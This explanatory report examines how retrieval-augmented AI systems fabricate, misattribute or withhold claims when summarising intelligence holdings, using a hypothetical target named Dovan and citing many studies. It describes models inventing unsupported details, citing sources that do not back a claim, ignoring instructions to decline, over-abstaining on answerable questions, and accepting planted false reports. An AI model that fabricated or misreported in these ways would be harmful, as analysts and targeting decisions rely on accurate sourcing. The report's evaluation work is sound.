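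An invented claim is harder to notice when the cited report supports the rest of the sentence. For example, a summary might say, "Dovan left the warehouse in autumn 2025 and now buys weapons for the Brigade from an office in Lenz (Report 2)." Report 2 contains nothing about weapons, but it does mention Dovan, the warehouse, the date and Lenz, and a reviewer who finds those details may well stop checking.

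Researchers call such an addition an extrinsic hallucination because it goes beyond the source, while an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that summaries that rephrase their sources are more prone to hallucination than summaries that copy whole sentences. Analysts usually want rephrased summaries because they can combine several reports into one account. To check one, a reviewer has to split each sentence into its claims and look for every claim in the source. Here, the reviewer would find no support for the weapons purchases, the detail most likely to move Dovan up a target list.

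## What retrieval grounding prevents and what it leaves

Retrieval grounding is meant to put the relevant report in the prompt. If that report names Dovan's superior, the model no longer has to guess the name. On simple questions, retrieval grounding prevents most fabrication.

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) asked three commercial retrieval products, and GPT-5.4 without any documents, 1,000 short factual questions three times each. GPT-5.4 alone got about 56 percent wrong, while the products, which could search 1,000 web documents, got 2 to 3 percent wrong. The study comes from CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products, but the company released the transcripts and its product did not come first.

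The test was easy for retrieval because each question had a single short answer, and a document in the collection contained that answer for 982 of the 1,000 questions. The products behaved very differently on the other 18. A request to summarize everything known about Dovan has no single answer, and the summary may draw on dozens of reports that disagree, so more steps can go wrong.

### From the holdings to the prompt

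Software first splits each document into passages, because whole documents would soon fill the prompt. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight fairly typical systems to answer questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. Each passage was 600 tokens, roughly 450 words. Neighbouring passages overlapped by 120 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one would usually appear whole in the next.

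Splitting a report into passages can separate a statement from its qualifications. Suppose Report 2 was five pages long and opened with a warning that the source had invented meetings before. A passage from page four would contain the move to Lenz without the warning, and the summary would probably omit the warning too. If the passage said only "he", the model would have to guess who had moved. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checked short extracts that two research systems had taken from web pages. In 4 percent of cases for one system and 6 percent for the other, the full page did not support the extract as it stood.

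The software then builds an index to find passages quickly. A keyword index matches the words of the question and gives rare words more weight. An embedding index turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search for Dovan's "workplace" can return a passage about his "office". Keyword search can miss a report that spells the name "Dován" or "Dowan". Embedding search may return a passage about a different logistics officer in a different port because its meaning is close to that of a passage about Dovan. The summary omits what was in a missed report, and it may treat the two officers as one person if the wrong passage is returned.

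Das and colleagues measured how much of the information needed for a correct answer was in the passages the search returned. For the GDPR, keyword search found 82 to 86 percent of it and embedding search about 66 percent. For the civil code, embedding search found about 80 percent, while keyword search found about 91 percent in the systems with OpenAI models and only 65 percent in the others. The paper does not explain this difference, and the model that writes the answer should not affect a search that happens before it. The searches missed between 9 and 35 percent of the needed information, in collections that each consisted of one law.

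Next, the software ranks the passages and keeps the top few (ten in these tests). The model never sees the rest. Ranking usually depends on similarity to the question, which is weak evidence that a passage is still valid. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal research tool that applied an abortion-law standard the US Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. Similarly, the 2021 database entry on Dovan might outrank the 2026 account of his move, because a record with a "workplace" field closely resembles the question "Where does Dovan work?"

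Finally, the software puts the chosen passages into the prompt, but the model can still fabricate. A survey of retrieval systems, *SoK* (2026), lists problems such as passages that are on topic but lack the necessary fact, documents that contradict each other, and long prompts in which the model overlooks text in the middle.

### From the prompt to a cited summary

While writing, the model may add something from its training, join two passages that do not belong together, or state a claim more firmly than the passage does. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, studied this last problem using a task that resembles an analyst's. They collected 300 news articles, court documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM five questions, from very broad to very specific, with 10,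 100 or 300 of the documents available.

Of the 40 answers, 12 (30 percent) contained at least one fabrication. NotebookLM had the lowest rate, with 2 of 15 (13 percent), while ChatGPT and Gemini each had a rate of 40 percent. The samples are small, and one more answer with a fabrication would have raised NotebookLM's rate to 20 percent. A single author judged all the answers, and the paper's counts of ChatGPT and Gemini answers are inconsistent.

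Retrieval alone does not explain why NotebookLM did better, since ChatGPT also searched the documents. (Gemini received all of them in the prompt.) The researchers credit NotebookLM's closer connection between text and citations. This is plausible, but they compared whole products, so they could not isolate the cause.

The type of error matters more than the rate. The tools seldom invented people or numbers, although they did fabricate several quotations. More often they described a document's purpose or audience without basis, or stated someone's opinion as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers.

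In an intelligence summary, this second habit would turn "According to the source, Dovan left the warehouse" into "Dovan left the warehouse". Every name, place and date would still match Report 2, so a reviewer who checks only names and numbers would miss the change. But the reader would no longer know that the claim rests on one person's word, which Directive 203 requires analysts to make clear.

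The legal tests seem to support this too. Claims that were missing from the reference answer came mostly from relevant passages, and Das and colleagues conclude that models tend to misread or overgeneralize good material. That inference is weaker than it looks, because their software counted any claim outside the reference answer as incorrect, even a true detail copied correctly from the law.

The last step is attaching citations. The model may write them along with the text, or software may add them afterwards. Either method can pair a claim with the wrong source, so a summary may be right about Lenz but cite the wrong report.

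### How often legal tools still fail

By early 2024, sellers of legal research tools claimed that retrieval had almost solved the problem of hallucination. A Thomson Reuters executive said it reduced hallucinations in one of its Westlaw tools "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with more than 200 questions and a preregistered method. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17 percent of its answers and the Westlaw tool in 33 percent. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated in 43 percent, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

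Those figures are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study because the companies have changed their products since. The study is still a useful example of how far a vendor's description can be from the results of an outside test.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a second paper on the eight systems by the same three researchers, gives newer figures. On a set of 317 questions, between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, depending on the system and the law. The best system overall combined keyword search with GPT-5, a 2025 model. On the GDPR, 1.5 percent of its claims were hallucinated, but 20.1 percent of its answers contained at least one such claim.

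Both figures can be true because the answers were long, with 17.9 claims on average. If a share *p* of claims is unsupported, and errors strike claims independently, then an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For the GDPR, this is 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24 percent. The table shows the same calculation for the civil code and for 142 more questions that a legal expert wrote.

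| Questions put to keyword search with GPT-5 | Hallucinated claims | Claims per answer | Affected answers, predicted | Affected answers, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, main test | 1.5% | 17.9 | 24% | 20.1% |
| Civil code, main test | 1.2% | 7.5 | 9% | 8.3% |
| GDPR, handwritten | 7.2% | 5.2 | 32% | 22.5% |
| Civil code, handwritten | 11.8% | 4.9 | 46% | 33.8% |

The prediction is too high each time, which suggests that errors cluster in some answers. The counts behind the first row confirm this. The system produced 51 hallucinated claims in 149 GDPR answers, or about 1.9 percent of all claims. The 1.5 percent is an average across answers, so short and long answers count equally. If errors were independent, a 1.9 percent rate would affect about 29 percent of answers. Differences in length explain only about 2 points of the gap.

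Of the 30 affected answers, 15 had one hallucinated claim and the other 15 had 36 in total. A reviewer who finds one therefore has about an even chance of finding another in the same answer, and should keep reading. Hagar and colleagues saw the same clustering in NotebookLM, whose affected answers averaged three fabrications each.

The longer a target package is, the more likely it is to contain an unsupported claim. At an error rate of 1.5 percent, a package with 100 claims would contain one or two unsupported claims on average. If errors were independent, about 78 percent of such packages would contain at least one. That share would be lower if errors clustered in particular packages, but even a low error rate per claim would still affect many of them.

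The 1.5 percent figure is probably too low for this purpose. It leaves out claims that are true but that no retrieved passage supports, which made up another 1.6 percent. The definition of an unsupported claim used for the Dovan summaries includes these, which brings the rate to about 3 percent. Software also labelled the claims, and it is unreliable in places. When the researchers compared it with a legal expert on a sample of GDPR claims, it identified only one of the seven that contradicted the law.

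The results for handwritten questions are more concerning. GPT-4 generated the questions in the main test from the laws, so their wording probably suited the search. When an expert wrote the questions, the share of hallucinated claims was about five times as high for the GDPR and ten times as high for the civil code. This is partly because the expert's set had more questions built on a false assumption. But even for general research questions about the civil code, the share of answers containing hallucinations rose from 10 to 31 percent, though there were only about 26 handwritten questions.

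The researchers say the main trends carried over to the second set of questions, which were handwritten. Llama, the weakest model, remained among the worst, but the best system changed. GPT-4 with embedding search beat GPT-5 with keyword search, hallucinating in 4 percent of GDPR answers and 9 percent of civil-code answers. An agency that chose a system from the main test alone would have picked the wrong one for its own experts' questions.

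### Research agents and their citations

Many newer tools search repeatedly, read what they find and write a long report with references. These reports are closer to what an analyst wants when asking for everything known about a person, but their citations are much less reliable than they look.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on the open web. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases.

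More searching made this worse. The share of GPT-5.4's cited facts that had support fell from 79 percent when the researchers allowed it two tool calls, such as searches, to 17 percent when they allowed 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 percent. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who clicked on a few and glanced at the pages would not have noticed the problem.

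The percentages may make the citations look worse than they were. A language model judged them and counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it, which may not be how the agent used them. Developers have released stronger models since. These factors don't easily explain why support fell so far as the same model searched more.

Hirsch and colleagues traced such errors to the stage that caused them in three open-source systems. In these systems, one model summarizes pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and a coordinating model assembles the report. Summaries of a single document were the most reliable part. Mistakes appeared in 0.9 percent of summary sentences in one system and 14.9 percent in another, which used a small model. When the third system summarized all the results of a search together, 62 percent of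 sentences had a mistake, counting bad citations as well as fabrications.

Citations supported 59 percent of the sentences that needed them in the best system's finished reports and 7 percent in the worst system's. Most of the best system's failures were citation errors, but about 31 percent were fabrications, which would mean that roughly one sentence in eight contained something its inputs did not support. The worst system, which ran entirely on the small model, failed mostly by inventing precise statistics and attributing them to real sources.

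These rates don't conflict with the 1.5 percent figure because they measure different things. In the legal tests, a claim counted as supported if any retrieved passage or the reference answer backed it, while in the tests of research agents, the *cited* source had to back it. Retrieval can therefore prevent most fabrication and still leave a reader unable to confirm much of the text from its references.

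Two simple changes to the best system each raised the share of supported sentences from about 65 to 70 percent in a test with 50 questions. One gave the coordinating model extracts from single documents instead of combined notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. The standard errors were around 4 points, so some of that gain could be chance. Still, the results favour summarizing each report separately and keeping the original wording available when a model combines them.

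Citations to nonexistent sources are easier to prevent. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses cited by ten older systems had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7 percent for two deep research agents combined and 4.8 percent for models with ordinary search. Most of that difference came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3 percent, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5 percent. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of cited addresses that were dead fell below 1 percent.

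An intelligence agency's software has a record of which reports it retrieved, so it could reject citations to any others. This check would stop a model from citing a nonexistent Report 4, but not from citing Report 3 for something in Report 2.

### What changes with classified holdings

No published test covers retrieval from classified holdings, so the effect of such holdings has to be inferred from how the retrieval steps work. Intelligence reports are often messy, incomplete or restricted to certain readers, whereas laws, news articles and web pages are mostly clean, complete text that everyone in a test may read.

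Access rules are probably the hardest difference to handle. Agencies keep some reports in compartments that only certain people may open, and search software must respect those limits. Suppose the analyst cannot access the compartment that holds Report 2. The search returns the 2021 entry, and the model writes that Dovan works at 14 Quay Street, with a correct citation. The summary contains no fabrication and matches the retrieved reports, but it would send a planner to a building now occupied by furniture workers. A notice that the search had withheld something might help, but the notice could itself reveal a secret. A reviewer with wider access could catch the error by running the search again, which is a good reason not to rely on the analyst's own results.

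Translation creates several spellings of the same name, and a keyword search may find only one of them. Garbled intercepts add gaps, which a model may fill with likely words. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest public test of translated reporting. Thirteen teams took part, and most of the report-writing entries produced English reports with citations from a collection of about four million news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian.

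The exercise has a strict scoring rule that would suit intelligence work. A sentence counts as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it on its own. Assessors who knew the languages made most of these judgments, and a language model made about a third after an error in distributing the work. However, the exercise used published news, which even in Arabic or Russian is far easier to read than the transcript of a call on a bad phone line.

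Code names are a particular problem for embedding search. If source reports refer to Dovan as LANTERN, an embedding model trained on public text may place them near reports about lighting. Keyword search will find those reports only if the analyst knows to search for LANTERN or the software keeps a list of aliases.

Duplicate reporting can make weak evidence look strong. If five reports repeat one source's account of the move to Lenz, they may take up five of the ten places in the prompt and displace a report that contradicts it. The model might then write that "multiple reports confirm" the move, even though all five rely on the same source. Removing identical passages could miss these duplicates, because each report may word the account differently. The software would need a record of where each report got its information, which is one reason Directive 206 calls for analysts to cite the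 most original source they can.

### Primer's claims of near-zero error

Some vendors already advertise very low error rates for the retrieval systems they sell to defence and intelligence customers. In October 2024 the American company Primer (2024) announced "near-zero hallucination rates" and 99.9 percent accuracy. After the model writes an answer, Primer's software compares each claim with the cited data and tries to correct errors before a user sees them. Primer said this step caught more than 99 percent of errors.

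Primer's figures for its error rate vary. In an interview for Ceder (2024), *Primer AI introduces near-zero hallucination update to AI platform*, its chief executive put the rate at 0.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for many other platforms. Primer's leaflet *RAG-Verification* also gives 0.3 percent, down from 9 percent for GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval, which would be a reduction of about 97 percent. A sponsored article in Breaking Defense, *For artificial intelligence to be mission-critical, it must hallucinate less*, puts the rate as low as 0.1 percent. The archived version of Primer's blog post *Hard vs. soft RAG fails* (2024) claims only that the system halves the rate.

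None of these pages describes the test questions, the documents, the number of answers or who judged them. It is also unclear whether 0.3 percent is the error rate per answer or per claim. The leaflet's criticism of systems that make an error once in ten uses suggests a rate per answer, but the checking step works on claims. If the rate is per claim, about 6 percent of summaries with 20 claims would contain an error.

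Primer has since softened some of its claims. In an editor's note on the October announcement, it says it has moved away from specific percentages and now emphasizes transparency and traceability. On another page, it says the problem is not completely solved and that it corrects around 95 percent of inaccuracies on the first attempt.

The checking step may well work, since comparing claims with their sources is a sensible way to find errors. But no independent test appears to have been published, and the Westlaw case shows why one is needed. An agency that uses the software could run its own test. If analysts checked 1,000 claims by hand, they would find about 3 errors at a rate of 0.3 percent, but about 45 at 4.5 percent, which is half the original rate of 9 percent.

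## What models do when no relevant report is found

Search software puts its top-ranked passages into the prompt even if none of them answers the question. If an analyst asks who commands Marek Dovan and no report names a superior, the model may still receive ten passages about Dovan, the Northern Brigade and the port of Tarsk. It can then either report that the answer is missing or supply a plausible name.

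### Four reasons for a missing answer

| Situation | Analyst's question | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No report exists | Who is Dovan's superior? | The retrieved reports do not name one. |
| The search missed a report, because Report 2 spells the name "Dowan" | Where does Dovan work now? | Quay Street in 2021. The search found nothing newer, and it tried only the spelling "Dovan". |
| The analyst is not cleared for Report 2 | Where does Dovan work now? | Quay Street in 2021. The search found nothing newer, and it covers only reports open to this user. |
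| The question assumes something false | Why did Dovan stay at Quay Street last winter? | According to Report 2, he left in autumn 2025. |

The model receives passages that lack the needed fact whether a report is absent, missed or restricted. It can accurately write only that these passages don't contain the answer, because "no report exists" would be a claim about the agency's entire holdings.

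The search software has more information, since it can record which spellings it tried and which reports it withheld. If a notice about restricted reports appears under every answer, it reveals nothing about any particular person. None of the experiments described below tests what models do when a report is withheld because the user lacks clearance.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) proposes a test to separate failed searches from failed answers. The test looks only at the question and the retrieved text. The context is sufficient if the text contains enough information to support a plausible, definite answer. Applying the test doesn't require knowing the right answer, and the text may be false. If the source behind Report 2 lied about the move to Lenz, the report would still be sufficient context for "Where does Dovan work?"

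*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the definition with a question about which laboratory contained the room that the "404" web error was named after. A passage that places Room 404 at CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what the error means is on topic but insufficient. Passages that point to different answers are insufficient unless something in them shows which answer is correct. Reports 1 and 2 give different workplaces for Dovan, but they are sufficient because their dates show which is newer. They would become insufficient if the software dropped the dates when it split the reports into passages.

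Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to label questions this way, after finding that it matched human labels in 93 percent of 115 examples. They then compared models with and without retrieved text. Retrieval improved overall performance but made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 18.6 percent. GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4 to 31.2 percent.

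Some of that fall is welcome, because the passages answered some of the questions. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model, gave wrong answers to 10.2 percent of questions with no context and 66.1 percent with insufficient context. The passages may not account for the whole rise, because the questions that retrieval failed to answer may have been harder than average.

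Blocking every answer when the context is insufficient would also block correct ones, because the larger models still answered 35 to 62 percent of such questions correctly, through trained knowledge, lucky guesses or partial clues in the text. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. This increased the share of given answers that were correct, with maximum gains of 2 to 10 percent depending on the model. An intelligence agency would lose fewer correct answers from a strict block, because trained knowledge seldom covers what its analysts ask.

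### Tests from 2026

Newer results are more encouraging about a single search but less encouraging about repeated searches. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models with 300 questions about features of the video game Minecraft. The search software used a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, which did not yet document those features. Models admitted ignorance more often with one search than with no search in 38 of 40 configurations (a configuration is a model with its step-by-step reasoning on or off).

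This finding shows that retrieved text does not necessarily make a model overconfident. It does not directly contradict the 2024 result, because Joren and colleagues counted abstentions over questions that the passages often answered, while the 300 Minecraft questions had no answer in the collection.

When models could request up to two more searches, they gave "don't know" answers less often in 30 of the 40 configurations. Accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 percent. Supplying ten passages instead of five also reduced "don't know" answers. Each extra search or passage adds related material, which may make the collection appear to cover the subject. Research agents might be especially prone to this.

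Thakur and colleagues also distinguished admitting ignorance from denying that something exists. One model, asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, answered that the game had no such item, so the protection was zero. The item had been added after the wiki copy was made, and the right answer was four points. Similarly, if a cable this morning named Dovan's new deputy and the software had not yet indexed it, the answer "There is no such deputy" would be as much a fabrication as an invented biography, and an analyst might find it more believable.

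*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a setting closer to that of an intelligence agency, in which a research group uses a system on its own computers to question its own papers. When the researchers removed the source paper for each question the system had answered correctly, it declined to answer about nine in ten of those questions with two models and eight in ten with a smaller one. It also produced no false citations to the local collection when they tested it with 300 invented references.

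Fischer and colleagues tested their own system on scientific papers, and it still answered one or two in ten questions when it no longer had the source. The system's design is probably a large part of why it did not answer more. The part that reads documents must find a supporting sentence before it answers, and it labels each result as resolved, not found or thin evidence. Fischer and colleagues note that a constraint in the code worked after two attempts to get the same behaviour through the prompt had failed.

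Commercial products vary far more. The test by Do Rosario and colleagues included 18 questions whose answers were not in the collection. Over 54 trials each, CustomGPT.ai's product gave an answer 16.7 percent of the time, OpenAI's 22.2 percent and Google's 98.1 percent. The first two rates are too close to rank on so few questions. Google's product answered this often despite an explicit instruction to decline, so an instruction alone is a weak safeguard.

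Google's product gave 53 answers, and 33 were correct because they concerned public facts that the model had learned in training. The researchers suspect that answering from training would produce confident fabrications when the questions concern private documents, but they did not test this. An agency could test it by asking about invented people, or by removing a report from a test collection and repeating a question that the report answers.

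A model that notices it lacks the information to answer a question may answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of questions that lacked essential information. After extra training, one model recognized the problem in its written reasoning 77.8 percent of the time but abstained only 63.6 percent of the time. Models trained to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it almost always abstained once they noticed that information was missing.

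Formal methods of analysis could make models more likely to fill gaps. Dimyanoglu (2026), in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, describes building a team of AI analyst agents as a weekend project and answers the title's question with "Apparently Not". The post begins with structured analytic techniques, which are group exercises meant to reduce bias and mental shortcuts. In one common technique, analysts compare evidence against competing explanations in a grid. When there is no evidence for a cell, a person can leave it empty, but a model might fill it from trained knowledge, making the grid look more thorough than it should. Dimyanoglu's project was one person's uncontrolled experiment, so it provides little evidence of how often agents do this.

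### Questions that assume something false

Das and colleagues included questions with a false premise in their legal tests. One question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the law has no such requirement. Many systems accepted the premise and based their answers on it.

The main test had only 13 of these questions, and GPT-5 with keyword search produced no hallucinated claims on them. On the larger set that a legal expert wrote, the same system made at least one hallucinated claim in 31 percent of its answers to false-premise questions about the GDPR and 32 percent of those about the civil code. For GPT-4 with embedding search, the rates were 12 and 6 percent.

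For GPT-5 with keyword search, 31 percent of answers to false-premise questions about the GDPR contained at least one hallucinated claim, compared with 16 percent for general research questions. On the civil code, the two rates were almost the same. These figures count any hallucinated claim in an answer, so they don't show how often a system accepted the false premise itself.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, studied this failure more directly, without retrieval. They gave 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 270 programming requests that were impossible to fulfil. Some broke a mathematical law, and others named a software package that did not exist. The models fabricated an answer 54 percent of the time and refused 31 percent. In most of the remaining cases they avoided fabrication in another way, such as by correcting a misspelled name.

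Models fabricated most often when asked about fictional packages with ordinary-looking names. For such names on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, they fabricated in 94 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent when the name was a misspelling of a real package. When one request named an invented package called "dotenv-vault-lite", 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. The largest model supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

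Larger models were much better at recognizing mathematical impossibilities, but even the largest models fabricated npm and Rust packages 85 percent of the time. General knowledge can't reveal that a plausible name was never used. If an analyst mistakenly asks when Dovan last met the invented Colonel Brandt, nothing about the name looks wrong, and a model could easily supply a date.

Requests phrased as routine documentation work also produced fabrications more often, at 64 percent compared with 43 percent for requests from someone learning the language. "Complete the section on Dovan's meetings with Brandt" might therefore lead to fabrication more often than "Did Dovan ever meet Brandt?"

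Dasu and colleagues recommend checking package names against the official registries. An agency could similarly check every name in a question against its holdings before the model answers, and warn the analyst if a name has no match. This check would stop the model from treating an unmatched name as established, though the lack of a match would not prove that the person does not exist.

### When an answer is worth the risk

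Kalai and colleagues, who argue that ordinary grading rewards guessing, propose a scoring rule with an explicit confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

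At *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. A model that is 80 percent confident that Dovan works in Lenz should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. At *t* = 0.95, a wrong answer loses 19 points. The model should then decline, because its expected score for the same answer is 0.8 − 0.2 × 19 = −3 points.

The penalty can change how products rank. Do Rosario and colleagues scored the three products they tested in this way, counting every answer to the 18 unanswerable questions as wrong. With a penalty of 1, Google's product came second, with 0.916 points per question to OpenAI's 0.925. With a penalty of 9, it came last. Extending their figures to a penalty of 19 gives about 0.55 for OpenAI's product, 0.40 for CustomGPT.ai's and 0.18 for Google's.

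The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model reports 96 percent confidence in each of 100 claims, but only 70 are right. At *t* = 0.95 it would give all 100 answers and score 70 − 30 × 19 = −500. Declining them all would have scored zero. An underconfident model also loses points. If it reports 90 percent confidence in each of 100 claims and 99 are right, it would decline them all and score zero, when answering would have scored 99 − 19 = 80.

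In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and varied it from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89 percent, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

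The researchers then applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. On the same exam, with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models scored better but stayed below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a way to train models to follow a threshold given in the prompt, which an earlier training method had failed to do.

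An agency should test a model's stated confidence before relying on it. Analysts could check a sample of claims against the reports and record how often the claims stated with 95 percent confidence are right. If only 80 percent are right, the software should treat claims at that stated level as 80 percent likely to be right.

### What over-abstention costs

A system can avoid fabrication by declining too many questions. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested several search methods on 51 questions. One agentic system declined all five unanswerable questions, but also eight that it could have answered. With a combination of keyword and embedding search, the model declined 12 answerable questions, and in 15 cases it did not receive the evidence.

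The instruction to answer only from the documents can have the same effect. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that answered about 84 percent of questions correctly from trained knowledge, but abstained every time when given that instruction and true but irrelevant passages. An agency would want this behaviour for questions about Dovan, but it would mostly waste the analyst's time on background that any atlas contains, such as which country a port is in.

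Declining to answer does more harm when a relevant report exists. An analyst who reads "no information found" may search by hand, which takes time, or may conclude that the agency knows nothing and leave the furniture workers at 14 Quay Street out of the assessment. Analysts who often find reports that the tool missed may also stop believing it when it declines correctly.

In vetting, an unnecessary abstention could help a bad target get approved. Suppose an agency's expert relies on a model that fails to find Report 2. With nothing to check the target against, the agency might abstain from the vote when it should have objected that Dovan had left the building, and the file would not show the conflict.

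Most of these tests ask for a single fact, so a model must either answer or decline. A summary can do both. For example, it can give Dovan's workplace as of 2021 and add that no retrieved report names his superior, so the analyst knows what to investigate.

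## When retrieved reports contradict what the model learned in training

A model can fill gaps in retrieved reports with what it learned in training, but what it learned may also contradict the reports.

Suppose General Anton Reva has commanded the Northern Brigade for a decade and appears in thousands of news articles. Reva dies in April 2026, months after the model's training ended, and an intercept from the next day mentions the funeral. If the summary still names Reva as commander, the model has overridden a correct report with what it learned in training, and staff may keep planning as if Reva were in command.

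The opposite error is to replace correct knowledge from training with a false claim from a report. Suppose the model has learned from years of shipping news that a terminal in Tarsk exports grain. A single source, who wants the terminal destroyed, falsely claims that it now stores rockets. The model makes this error if its summary says the terminal stores rockets.

In both cases a report contradicts something the model learned, and the report's text alone may not show which is right. A model that always follows the report will get Reva right and the terminal wrong, while one that always follows its training will do the reverse.

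### From stubborn models to gullible ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When they asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". Using only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, they calculated a memorization ratio:

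original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

Larger models seemed more likely to ignore the passage. On questions resembling the training data, the ratio rose from under 15 percent for the smallest model to at least 50 percent for one nearly 200 times its size.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that clumsy editing explained much of this. A passage that calls London the US capital but then mentions the Washington Monument is easy to distrust. So they instead had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting the contradicting answer. GPT-4's memorization ratio was only 9 percent when it received two such passages and nothing else.

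However, the ratio was 65 percent with one passage on each side, and still 50 percent when two of three passages contradicted GPT-4's original answer. A model might therefore accept a report of Reva's death on its own but not when it is also given an old profile of the general.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both errors on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. The researchers altered the answers in the documents, with changes ranging from slight to absurd. In one example, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of a drug as 20 milligrams when it had no document. The correct figure was 30. The model answered 30 when the document gave 30, and 45 when the researchers changed the figure to 45. When they changed it to 300, the model went back to 20.

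Across the subjects, models followed the document less often when its value was further from their own answer and when they were more confident in that answer. For every 10 points of extra probability a model gave its own answer, its preference for the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it followed the document 61 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus. When the document was right and the model was wrong, all six models kept their own answer in only 4 to 7 percent of cases. By 2024, models in this kind of test more often erred by accepting a wrong document than by rejecting a correct one.

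A model's confidence in what it learned in training offers some protection against a wild lie about a famous subject, but a competent deceiver would make a modest, plausible change to something obscure. Without a document, GPT-4o could answer only 9 percent of the news questions, and it would presumably do even worse on questions about a warehouse in Tarsk.

### Current models

Newer models still make both errors. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a one-sentence false statement before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98 percent. When the models had given their own answer earlier in the conversation, these rates fell to about 85 percent, ranging from about 95 percent for the least-known subjects to 71 percent for the best-known.

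Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested GPT-5.2 with longer passages. When told to use only its own knowledge, the model scored 89.2 percent if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7 percent if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8 percent if the contradiction was implausible. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage.

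A model can override a report without repeating the answer it learned in training. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on documents in which fictitious details replaced real ones. When the models failed on questions that required reasoning, they gave the original real-world answer in only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of cases. A reviewer who looks only for outdated facts might miss most such errors.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether models warn the user when a document contradicts what the models learned in training. They wrote false documents on 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that five models could answer reliably without help. In a multiple-choice test that also drew on two older question sets, about a third of the answers flagged the conflict. GPT-5.4 flagged it most often.

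The researchers then embedded the documents in realistic writing tasks. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. It was also harder to tell which statements came from the document and which from the model when the document was more formal, which is a concern for intelligence reports because they are deliberately formal.

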